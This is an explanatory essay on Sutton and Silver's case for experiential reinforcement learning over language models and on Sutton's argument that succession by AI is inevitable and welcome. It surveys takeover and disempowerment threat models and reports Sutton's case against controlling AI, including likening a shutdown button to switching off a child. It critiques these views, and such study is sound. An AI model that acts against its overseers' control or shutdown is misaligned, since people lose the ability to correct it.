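# How reinforcement-learning pioneers who champion learning from experience view the dangers of AI

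## Who are the advocates of learning from experience, and what do they say language models lack?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After acting, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it learns which actions bring the largest total reward in the long run. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton laid the field's modern foundations in the 1980s. Many people first heard of RL in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program that David Silver's team built at the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

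Sutton and Silver both think that language models, today's dominant kind of AI, learn from the wrong source. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict human-written text, and its makers then often refine it with RL. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Sutton and Silver want AI to learn from experience, meaning the consequences of its own actions, rather than from records of what people said or did. Speaking only for himself, Sutton also argues that people should embrace AI as the next stage in the universe's development and resist centralized control in the name of safety.

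### Observe, act, receive reward, adjust

Sutton often mentions squirrels in his interviews, and a squirrel at a bird feeder shows how learning from experience works. It sees the feeder, jumps, and either gets nuts or falls off, which makes it a little more or a little less likely to try that jump next time. Then the cycle starts again from wherever it landed. A reinforcement-learning agent runs the same loop in software. Without a list of correct actions to copy, it takes in an observation, picks an action, receives a reward and adjusts.

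Delay makes this hard. A chess player learns the result only at the end, and has to work out which of forty moves deserves the credit. Sutton's solution, which he published in 1988, is temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps a value function V, an estimate of how much reward it can expect from any situation s onward, and corrects that estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

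Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the surprise, the gap between what the agent expected and how things now look. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 0.50, takes a piece, and now puts it at 0.70. With no reward yet, γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the surprise is 0.20, and the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.52. It also becomes more likely to make that move. The example, though not the numbers, comes from Sutton's September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*.

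In the same interview, Sutton listed the parts of a complete agent. A policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, and a perception component works out what situation the agent is in. A transition model holds the agent's beliefs about what will happen if it takes a given action. He said the agent learns this model from everything it senses, of which reward is a small but crucial part.

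According to *Learning from experience*, from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton, Sutton's other contributions include actor-critic methods, in which one component acts while another estimates value, and Dyna, a design that combines learning, planning and reacting. Barto supervised Sutton's doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and the two wrote the field's standard textbook and shared the 2024 Turing Award. Barto also worked on intrinsic motivation, in which an agent generates some of its own reward, for instance when it encounters something it failed to predict.

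Silver, once Sutton's doctoral student, showed how much these ideas could achieve with large neural networks and a lot of computing power. AlphaGo began by learning from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games, learned Go, chess and shogi purely by playing against itself, and became stronger at Go than AlphaGo. Much of the later argument about language models is over how far that result generalizes.

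### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that methods able to exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a wide margin. He explained that computing gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers work on a project for a few years and treat the available computation as fixed. Within those years, adding human expertise is the quickest way to improve a system, and researchers find it satisfying. Progress then flattens, and as computation gets cheaper, general methods (search and learning) overtake the systems built on human expertise.

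Sutton gave four cases in which general methods beat systems built on human knowledge. In 1997 massive search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In the 1970s, statistical models of speech beat systems that relied on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract in a competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering things, and leave the discoveries to the agent.

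The essay generalizes from historical cases that Sutton picked, and he didn't count the attempts that went the other way. His vision example doesn't entirely fit his argument either. He noted that modern networks keep the idea of convolution, which is human knowledge about images, though very general.

Patel pointed out that many people cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to scale up language models. Sutton replied in 2025 that the models do take advantage of computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, so systems that learn from experience may supersede them. In August 2026, in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said language models were a positive example of the lesson because they allowed enormous scaling, and a negative one because the internet is finite and relying on it eventually holds the method back.

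### Four features of an agent that learns from experience

Silver and Sutton set out their proposal in April 2025 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter from a forthcoming MIT Press book. Crouse (2025) reported on the chapter that month in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* Silver and Sutton describe a shift away from an "era of human data". They think human text good enough to improve a strong system is running out, and that new theorems or technologies lie outside that text anyway. Their agents differ from the language models of the time in four respects.

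An agent that learns from experience does so continuously, over months or years. The chatbots these advocates had in mind answer a question and carry little or nothing over to the next conversation. A health assistant that learned continuously would follow one person's sleep and exercise over many months and adapt its advice, even when a step brings no immediate benefit.

The agent's actions and observations are grounded, meaning they connect it to an environment and not only to a person typing. It might operate a computer through the ordinary screen interface, run code, point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory.

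Silver and Sutton also argue for grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. In much language-model training, a human rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits performance, because an agent can't find a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. With a grounded reward, someone might eat a cake and report whether it was tasty, instead of an expert rating the recipe. Human feedback can therefore be grounded, as long as it reports a consequence. They also suggest that a neural network could combine measured signals, such as heart rate or exam results, into a reward that suits the user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction could be used to keep correcting the combination.

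Finally, the agent may reason in ways that are not human. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and they worry that an agent taught to reason like people will inherit their errors. An agent that learned to reason from the thinkers of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by making predictions and checking them, so the agent needs a model of the world that predicts what its actions will do, and it needs to correct that model as results come in.

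### The case against language models

The dead-end claim is that language models will not become general intelligence, however far their makers scale them, and that systems that learn from experience will replace them. The phrase "dead end" comes from the title of Patel's interview with Sutton. In the interview, Sutton himself said he expected that learning from experience "could perform much better and be much more scalable", though he was less tentative about his reasons.

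Sutton began with the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which he likes, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He said a language model has no goals concerning the world. Patel suggested that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a goal. Sutton replied that it isn't one in any substantive sense, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. Patel then brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after RL training. Sutton agreed that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is more like computation, while the empirical world has to be learned.

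I think that concession matters more than it seemed to in the conversation, because it moves the dispute from language models to the kind of feedback they get. Software is an awkward case for Sutton because a model that writes a program, runs it and sees it fail has faced a consequence of its own action. Silver and Sutton had named such training as a sign that the transition was under way.

Sutton argued that because language models have no goal, they also have no ground truth. In RL the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can test any prior belief about what to do. A language model in conversation gets no signal about whether it said the right thing. Sutton thinks this also undermines the popular idea that text gives a model good prior knowledge, because prior knowledge has to be an initial guess about some truth, and he sees no truth for a language model's knowledge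 to be a guess about.

Sutton's last argument was that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they do not change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that one can ask a model how a user is likely to respond, and that training consists of predicting the next token and updating on the error. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model itself should say, not how the world will respond. Patel seems to have the stronger argument about prediction, since the training text is full of people replying to one another. Sutton's point holds up better for the period after training, when a wrong prediction does not change the weights.

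They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought they learn largely by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could reason out from scratch how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation must copy its elders. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called imitation a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction. He argued that an infant waving its arms has no examples of the right muscle movements. Patel also pointed out that no animal can make semiconductors, and said that researchers need to understand what makes humans special. Sutton thought it was obvious that they need to understand what humans share with other animals instead. He thought understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "a small veneer on the surface".

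### Could a language model be the starting point?

In his main reply, Patel agreed that most computation will eventually go into learning from experience and that continual learning is necessary. But he asked why that learning can't begin with a language model, whose knowledge of human text lets it get some answers right from the start, so that there is something to reward.

Sutton said that in every case behind the bitter lesson, one could have started with human knowledge and then added the scalable method. In his view, this isn't bad in principle, but in practice it "has always turned out to be bad", because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. He said this psychological explanation was speculation.

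The main question is whether a pattern in the history of AI holds in this case. AlphaZero is the best evidence for Sutton, since it dropped the human games and improved. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play itself millions of times. A human starting point helps more where random trial rarely produces anything worth rewarding. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics and Silver and Sutton's own leading example, fits Patel's picture rather well. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs, most of them by human mathematicians, and then generated a hundred million more through RL. The human knowledge in the 2019 essay was also mostly knowledge that researchers wrote in by hand, whereas a language model acquires its knowledge through a general learning method, which weakens the analogy somewhat.

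The joint paper is milder than Sutton alone on this point and does not require abandoning language models. Silver and Sutton wrote that imitating humans "in isolation" probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence across many important tasks. But they thought existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation, and that an agent might use a language model's computations while planning.

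Silver has since sounded less accommodating toward language models. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided "an amazing shortcut", and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. The interviewer reported that Silver believes the attempt to reach superintelligence through language models will fail.

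### Weights that never change

In August 2026 Sutton put his complaint more simply, when he and Khurram Javed, his former student and now his business partner, spoke to the Sequoia investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin. Huang suggested that assistants do learn, because they store memories of their users and adapt within a conversation. Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." A model forms all its new concepts while its weights are adjusting, and he wants them to keep adjusting permanently, including while the model is in use. This is called continual learning.

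Silver and Sutton used a broader definition in 2025. In a footnote to their paper, they allow an RL algorithm to adapt "by any means", including in-context adaptation, where the model responds to earlier events in its input while its weights stay fixed. By that definition, a language model that tries one approach to a problem, sees it fail and switches to another is already doing a little of what they ask for. Javed was also more careful than Sutton. He named two models from the coding company Cursor whose weights are updated from use, though in large batches pooled from many users, which is little help to one person who wants to teach a model something specific.

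The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a whole network on one new example damages what it already knew. Sutton called this "totally curable" and proposed two changes. The first gives every weight its own learned step size (the α above), so that most weights barely move and old knowledge survives. The second keeps adding new units with random weights, whereas ordinary training adds randomness only at the start and gradually uses it up. Sutton's group had published a version of the second idea in *Nature* under the name continual backprop. The cure is still a research plan, and Sutton hoped to combine both ideas at scale in the next couple of years.

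Javed doubted that anyone could add these algorithms to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. But he thought a company could train a new foundation model with them, and said pre-training itself was fine. The 2026 argument is therefore mainly against freezing the weights, and much less against learning from text.

The demand for continual learning rests on the big world hypothesis, which Javed wrote up as a paper. According to this hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent can never know it all and must keep learning. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two systems of equal size cannot fully model each other. Any agent therefore works with rough approximations, and does best to fit them to the part of the world it is in. For example, an employee becomes useful by learning the habits of particular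 clients and colleagues, which nobody could have taught in advance.

Sutton used the hypothesis to argue that synthetic data, the machine-generated training material AI companies use to try to get past the limits of the internet, is "just a big mistake", because any world a program generates is a small one. Huang countered that many self-driving cars learn mainly in simulation and then work on real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the gaps between simulator and road by hand, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator. His point about the work involved is fair, but it doesn't show that the engineers' approach fails, and they evidently find the work worth doing for a task as valuable as driving.

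Sutton estimated that language models account for "like 20 percent or a quarter" of intelligence. He gave no measure behind the number, so it mainly shows his attitude, which had warmed since the veneer remark a year before. In the same answer he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but he was frustrated that the breakthrough "has to pretend to be all of AI".

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

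Both men now run companies based on these views. In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton's announcement that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". The new company is in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. It shares its name with a design that Sutton presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. His abstract, *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS), describes an agent that learns continually in all its parts and invents its own abstractions. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, sets itself the subtask of attaining it, learns a behaviour that does so, learns what tends to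 follow from that behaviour, and then plans using what it has learned.

According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb. Javed admitted to Huang and Lin that today's hardware can't do it, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory probably takes more power than that. Sutton defends the target by calculating that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so the team would need to run the agent on about 2,000 watts now.

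Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is larger and, on pre-training, more radical. When Silver left Google DeepMind, Fortune (2026) reported from company filings that he had become a director on 16 January 2026. He kept his professorship at University College London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which Fortune (2026) called Europe's largest seed investment ever. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. They are investors announcing a deal and may have put it as boldly as they could. If their description is accurate, Silver's company rules out the pre-training that Sutton's co-founder is willing to allow.

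### Sutton's three claims in one talk

In February 2026 Sutton gave a talk, *The future of AI*, at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles. In the abstract, he writes that today's AI learns from human data, but future AI will learn from experience and be much more powerful because it can continually learn new knowledge. He also argues that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both "we should avoid centralized control based on fear/safety and seek decentralized cooperation". Finally, he says AI can be seen as an inevitable stage in how the universe develops, which he considers a reason to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

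The abstract contains no argument that leads from the technical point to the other two. Someone could accept that learning from experience will win and conclude that AI therefore needs more control, since its makers will have less say over what it learns. Silver has publicly endorsed the technical claim. In their joint paper, he and Sutton acknowledged that experiential learning "will increase certain safety risks", because people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and they called for further research to make the transition safe.

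## Why does Sutton think AI will inevitably succeed humans?

The abstract of Sutton's Los Angeles talk calls AI inevitable without giving a reason. He had given his reasons five months earlier, near the end of the interview with Patel, as an argument in four parts:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
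3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence (intelligence well beyond that of any human).
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Succession here means that most power and resources pass from humans to AI systems, or to humans who use AI to augment themselves. He said the four parts of his argument "seem clear and sure to happen" but leave room for both good and bad outcomes.

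### From "very probably" to "sure to happen"

Most of the argument already appears in the slides of Sutton's talk *Creating Human-level AI*, from around 2015. He asked whether AI would inevitably happen if it was possible, and answered "Very probably, say 90%". He made an exception for the possibility that humanity might destroy itself first. Otherwise, he expected economic incentives to push towards human-level AI and beyond, and he doubted that anyone could forbid it, because there was "too much value, too many independent actors". He also wrote that the new beings would inevitably be much more powerful than people are now, but he didn't explain how intelligence would turn into power.

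In July 2023, Sutton gave the talk *AI Succession* at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Jack Clark (2023), who works at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 340* that Sutton expected humanity to create machines that would surpass it and then replace it as the main force behind progress. According to Clark, Sutton didn't claim that the machines would kill anyone, and thought humanity could arrange a "comfortable retirement" for itself if it managed the transition carefully.

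By September 2025, Sutton's emphasis had changed. Speaking to Patel, he didn't mention a comfortable retirement and warned against feeling that "we are here first, we should always have it in a good way". He also named augmented humans as possible successors. Clark's summary leaves them out, but the idea predates the 2023 talk. Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) describes his goal as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings.

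He had also become more confident. The 90 percent on his old slides applied only to whether AI would happen, but in 2025 he treated the transfer of power as sure too. If each of the four parts of his argument had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the whole argument would have only a 66 percent chance.

The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reported that he presented the same four points in Shanghai that September as "tenets of realistic AI prognostication". Xinmin Evening News (2025) reported that he said superintelligent AI or augmented humans would soon surpass today's human intelligence. He gave Patel no date.

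### Can divided states hold a technology back?

Sutton is right that humanity has no single government or plan, but states can hold back a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. They only have to agree that it is dangerous, or that they would rather not face rivals who have it.

Some attempts to restrict dangerous technologies failed quickly. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions, because he feared a German bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and German scientists soon alerted their government. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then expanded a huge secret programme to make them.

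Other attempts at restraint gained time. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted only months, but it gave them time to write safety rules, and they agreed to resume under those rules when they met at Asilomar in California the following February. Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today.

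Human cloning is the best case against Sutton's claim that AI will inevitably succeed humans. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 and monkeys two decades later, yet nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, and dozens of countries forbid it. The norm against editing the genes of human embryos for pregnancy held less well. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke it in 2018, and a court sent him to prison the next year.

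Restraint seems to have worked best where there was little to gain or the materials were hard to get. Few people want a clone, and there's little money in making one. Nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for. AI promises enormous profits, which supports Sutton's argument. The most capable AI systems depend on large numbers of specialized chips, and governments could try to control those as they control nuclear material. But if Sutton's research succeeded and a trillion-parameter agent ran on 20 watts, such control would become much harder.

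Sutton treats the lack of central control as a fact about the world, but he also argues for it. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a 2025 talk in Edmonton in which he criticized letters calling for a pause and proposals to limit computing power. These would matter little if coordination were impossible. He could reasonably reply that failed attempts at control also do harm, but then the absence of a common policy is partly something he is arguing for, so he can't also use it as a fixed premise to show that AI will succeed humans whatever people decide.

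Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is more hopeful that countries will cooperate to prevent an AI takeover. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* quotes him as saying that "people cooperate when interests are aligned". He argued that no country wants AI to take over, so any country that found a way to prevent it would gladly share the method. But a common fear can produce cooperation without ending a race, as when Washington and Moscow both wanted to avoid nuclear war and signed treaties, yet also built tens of thousands of warheads.

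### Will researchers figure out intelligence?

Sutton's slides defend the technical parts more fully than he did with Patel. He reasons that if people are biological machines, researchers will eventually reverse-engineer them. Researchers can then improve on the design because they have materials that evolution lacked, can make larger changes than evolution does, and can try things much faster. He sees human-level intelligence as the point evolution happened to reach, and sees no reason for progress to stop there.

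The entrepreneur Erik Larson rejects this reasoning in his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Campanella (2024), writing in Project Syndicate, Larson thinks people know too little about their own minds to reproduce them, and that human intelligence doesn't reduce to calculation and problem solving. The first objection only slightly weakens Sutton's argument, because the ignorance may be temporary and he sets no deadline. If intelligence is not computation at all, his argument fails. But machines keep doing things that people once thought needed more than calculation, and each time this second objection looks weaker.

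Go is a good example, though Sutton's forecast was too cautious. In his slides, he projected from the steady improvement of Go programs that a computer would be world champion in 2025, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years earlier. Although Go is a narrow, well-defined domain and so offers little evidence of how soon general intelligence will arrive, the programs did not slow down when they reached human level.

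Sutton admits that his approach is unfinished. At MIT, he said of reliable continual learning that "we don't have it yet", and that this was the main reason he couldn't show his Oak design working at large scale, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He still thought the core of an intelligent agent might take about five pages of code, and that textbooks would one day explain it.

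Five pages of code would describe how the agent learns, but what it had learned would be in its weights, and Sutton wants the agent to acquire that knowledge itself rather than have people put it there. So researchers could fully understand the learning method and still have little idea what a particular agent believed or was about to do. Sutton told Patel that humanity is moving to "designed intelligence, intelligence that we do understand how it works". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, thinks the opposite is happening. "We don't understand the things that we build," he said in a 2023 discussion, according to a transcript on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Succession doesn't depend on who is right, since people can build a system they don't understand, but the odds of a good outcome depend on it a great deal.

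### Does power go to the most intelligent?

Sutton's argument depends mostly on the claim that power follows intelligence, which he stated in a single sentence in the interview. The claim looks weak when applied to individuals. Intelligence test scores have a correlation of only about 0.2 with income, and the most powerful people owe much to inheritance, ambition, allies and luck. Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states, and he did not suggest that the few who do are the cleverest.

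Between groups, the record is mixed. In the thirteenth century the Mongols conquered Song China, which was richer and more technologically advanced. The industrial powers that dominated much of the world in the nineteenth century had accumulated more science, machinery and organization than the people they ruled, but they need not have had better brains. This still gives Sutton some support if what matters is how much a group can learn and how well it can pool what it learns. He and Patel discussed an AI that sends copies of itself to learn different things and report back, which no human organization can do.

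The comparison between species is the best evidence for Sutton's view. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival depends largely on what people do to their forests. But humans had brains of modern size for about 200,000 years before they farmed, and Neanderthals, whose brains were just as large, died out. Intelligence seems to have brought dominance only once people could accumulate knowledge over generations. The comparison is also a single case, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees may not resemble the one between superintelligent AI and the people who own it.

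McCarthy's definition makes intelligence only one part of the ability to achieve goals. The other parts include money, weapons, legal rights and people's trust, and a newly built AI starts with none of these.

Intelligence doesn't obviously bring a wish for power either. Many brilliant people have no interest in ruling anyone, and an AI need not have the drive for status that evolution gave humans. But the philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that disempowering humanity would help an AI achieve a wide range of goals, so an AI whose goals differed from its designers' would try to do it even if it didn't value power for its own sake. His reasoning is strongest for an AI with large, open-ended goals, because one with a modest task and a short deadline has much less to gain from taking over.

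Power could also shift without any AI wanting it. A bank might let software decide on loans because the software makes fewer mistakes, and then other banks would have to do the same or lose money. If this happened in company after company, and then in armies and ministries, people could lose most of their influence even though every system did what its owner asked. This may be the most plausible way for Sutton's claim to come true, and it fits the economic pressure he describes in his slides. But people don't always lose power when they delegate decisions. Rich people employ fund managers who know far more than they do about investing, and usually keep their fortunes because the money is legally theirs. Whether people kept their influence would depend largely on whether laws like that survived once AI systems did most of the work of running the economy and the state.

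People would also have some say in how much independence to give the machines. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, by Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat, describes a 2023 discussion in Toronto in which Sutton argued that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI. But people could refuse to grant it. Sutton's best answer is his point about independent actors, since only a few of them would need to agree.

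### How much does "inevitable" settle?

The four parts of Sutton's argument don't imply a date, though he has estimated elsewhere when human-level AI might arrive. An event that is sure to happen "over time" could be ten years away or five hundred. If it is ten, a pause of even a few years, like the biologists' pause but longer, might greatly help the people who have to prepare.

"AI or augmented humans" also covers very different futures. In one, ordinary people use AI to improve their own abilities and continue to vote and own things. In another, a small group with the best systems rules everyone else. In a third, machines run the world and no people are left. Because all of these count as succession, Sutton's prediction is easier to defend but a poor guide to what anyone should do.

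Patel accepted all four parts of Sutton's argument and its conclusion, but still wanted to influence the result. He compared AI to children, because parents can't plan their children's lives but can try to raise them with good values. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. But he also said that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary, neither of which is guaranteed even if succession is inevitable.

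Calling succession inevitable also carries a psychological risk. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why people come to favour succession, lists the wish to be on the winning side as one reason, since it tempts people to embrace whatever seems inevitable. This doesn't show that Sutton is wrong, and he has held much the same view since long before AI looked like winning. But it is a good reason to judge his forecast separately from his view that succession is welcome.

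### The same premises in arguments for catastrophe

Several people who fear AI begin with premises close to Sutton's. In an October 2023 lecture covered in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, Hinton said that AIs would take over and called humanity a passing stage. Dung begins his argument for catastrophe with the premises that it is possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and that incentives and failures of coordination mean someone will build it if they can. He adds that it is hard to give an AI the goals its designers intended, and concludes that AI would permanently disempower humanity, which could mean extinction.

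Yudkowsky agrees with Sutton that superintelligence is possible and that humans would not stay in charge of it. But he doesn't think it will inevitably be built, and has campaigned for an international agreement to prevent that. He and Sutton disagree partly about whether divided states can act together, and partly about whether the builders will understand what they have made.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also accepts the technical forecast. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he told fellow researchers that they had to plan for AI that exceeds human capabilities, and that almost nobody thought such systems impossible. He said most of them considered human control essential, and he disagreed with those who would rather have the planet populated by intelligent machines than by people. Sutton has not proposed getting rid of people, but he rejects the idea that humans can or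 should control every AI. On the slides from around 2015, he compared such control to slavery and warned that "if we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries". He wanted people to accept that they would not control all AIs, and to set up legal, political and social arrangements for sharing power with them.

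## Should people welcome succession by AI?

Richard Sutton and Stuart Russell expect much the same machines but feel very differently about them. People could dread succession even if it is inevitable, and Sutton argues separately that they should be glad of it. He told Patel that he encourages people "to think positively about it", partly because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and finding out how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also asks people to look at succession from the universe's point of view instead of the human one.

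### From replication to design

Sutton sees four great stages in the history of the universe. Dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and now living things are producing designed entities. Everything alive so far is what he calls a replicator, which makes copies without understanding them. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers who did understand intelligence could change a mind deliberately, and the AIs they built could design further AIs, until design replaced replication. Sutton calls this the age of design, a phrase he used in the title of his first big public talk after the Turing Award, recorded in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

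His own technical plans don't fit the scheme neatly. In August 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said nobody would train each intelligent robot from scratch, because it would be easy to copy one that had already learned and let it continue from there. If the owners don't know what its weights contain, this copying is replication in Sutton's sense. People would have designed the learning method, but the knowledge would pass from copy to copy, much as genes are passed on.

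An event can also be great without being good, like the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs. And in Sutton's sequence, new stages have mostly existed alongside the old ones. Stars went on shining after planets formed, and life spread over the Earth without destroying it. If designed minds are next, that pattern suggests they would exist alongside replicators. To conclude that AI will succeed humans, Sutton has to rely on his claim that power goes to the most intelligent, and that claim doesn't show that the result would be good.

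### Mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He thought that culture already evolved much faster than genes, and that machines able to carry it on by themselves would no longer need people. As a precedent, he cited the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first living things were clay crystals, which made use of organic molecules until those molecules could reproduce without them. Moravec thought people were now in the position of the crystals.

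Moravec expected the machines to work for people for a while and then, like grown children, leave to seek their own fortunes while their aged parents "silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about the people who made them. He also described how people could join them. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a patient's brain, writes a program that behaves identically, switches the program in and removes the layer, then repeats the process until the patient's mind is running on a computer. Moravec considered this survival, because he thought a person is a pattern, not the body that carries it. His artificial descendants and uploaded humans are close to Sutton's "digital intelligence or augmented humans". In *The AI Apocalypse*, the essayist Ruby Thelot (2026) describes Moravec as one of the originators of a techno-utopian dream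 in which technology frees the mind from a mortal body.

Sutton also talks about AI as offspring, though with less certainty than Moravec. He told Patel that people could regard AIs as their children and celebrate what they achieve, or regard them as alien and be horrified. This felt to him like a choice, but he wondered how it could be one when people hold their views so strongly. He has also used the comparison to argue against controlling AI. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he asked the Wall Street Journal whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing.

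Most parents would be appalled by the button because a child is a person with a life to lose. The comparison assumes that an AI has such a life too, which is disputed. Societies also restrain other people's grown children, with courts and prisons. And comparing AIs to children fits poorly with the age of design, since in Sutton's account children differ from designed things because nobody understands how to make them any other way. Someone who can choose what a new mind will want is responsible for that choice in a way no parent is. Sutton could fairly answer that a designed agent can still grow up, because it acquires most of its character from experience.

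But that answer weakens the family tie between people and AI. Moravec could call the machines "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*) because he imagined them carrying on human culture. Sigal Samuel reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that a researcher from a leading AI company gave a similar reason in 2025 for accepting human extinction. The researcher said the human spirit would live on in AIs because they train on human text. This describes language models much better than the agents Sutton wants to build, because an agent that learned everything from its own experience would inherit very little from people except its learning algorithm.

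### What Sutton wants people to accept

Sutton warned Patel against feeling entitled to the future and asked how much control one species on one planet should have over it. He thought it appropriate for people to look after their families and their own goals, which they can influence. But he found it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go a particular way, because others will want a different future and the two sides will fight.

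Sutton also connects people's feelings about AI to their feelings about the present. Someone who thinks the world is in good shape will be suspicious of change. Sutton thinks the world is "pretty bad" and humanity's record is far from perfect, even if it is the best there has been, so he is open to change.

It is harder to say how much loss Sutton would accept. Garrison Lovely's Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI* recounts a 2015 talk in which Sutton imagined that everything failed and AI killed everyone, then asked whether it would be so bad if some other intelligence, rather than humanity, were the last word. He told Lovely that biological extinction was "not the point", because humanity's understanding, intelligence and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". He was saying that the most important thing would survive the death of every human, not that anyone should die.

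His recent remarks are gentler. He told Patel it was "very important" that change be voluntary and not imposed on people. When Alfred Lin asked him in the August 2026 Sequoia Capital interview whether humans would become irrelevant if his company succeeded, he answered, "I don't think that's true at all", and said the world would become more exciting and interesting for them. He said language models were the ones at risk of becoming irrelevant. These remarks are compatible with his earlier ones, since someone can expect humans to thrive and also think their extinction would be bearable. But he gave no argument for the denial, and he was a founder talking to investors. The denial also needs reconciling with his forecast that power will pass to the most intelligent, because people with little power can lead interesting lives, as retired people can, only as long as whoever has the power lets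 them.

### What would a successor have to be like?

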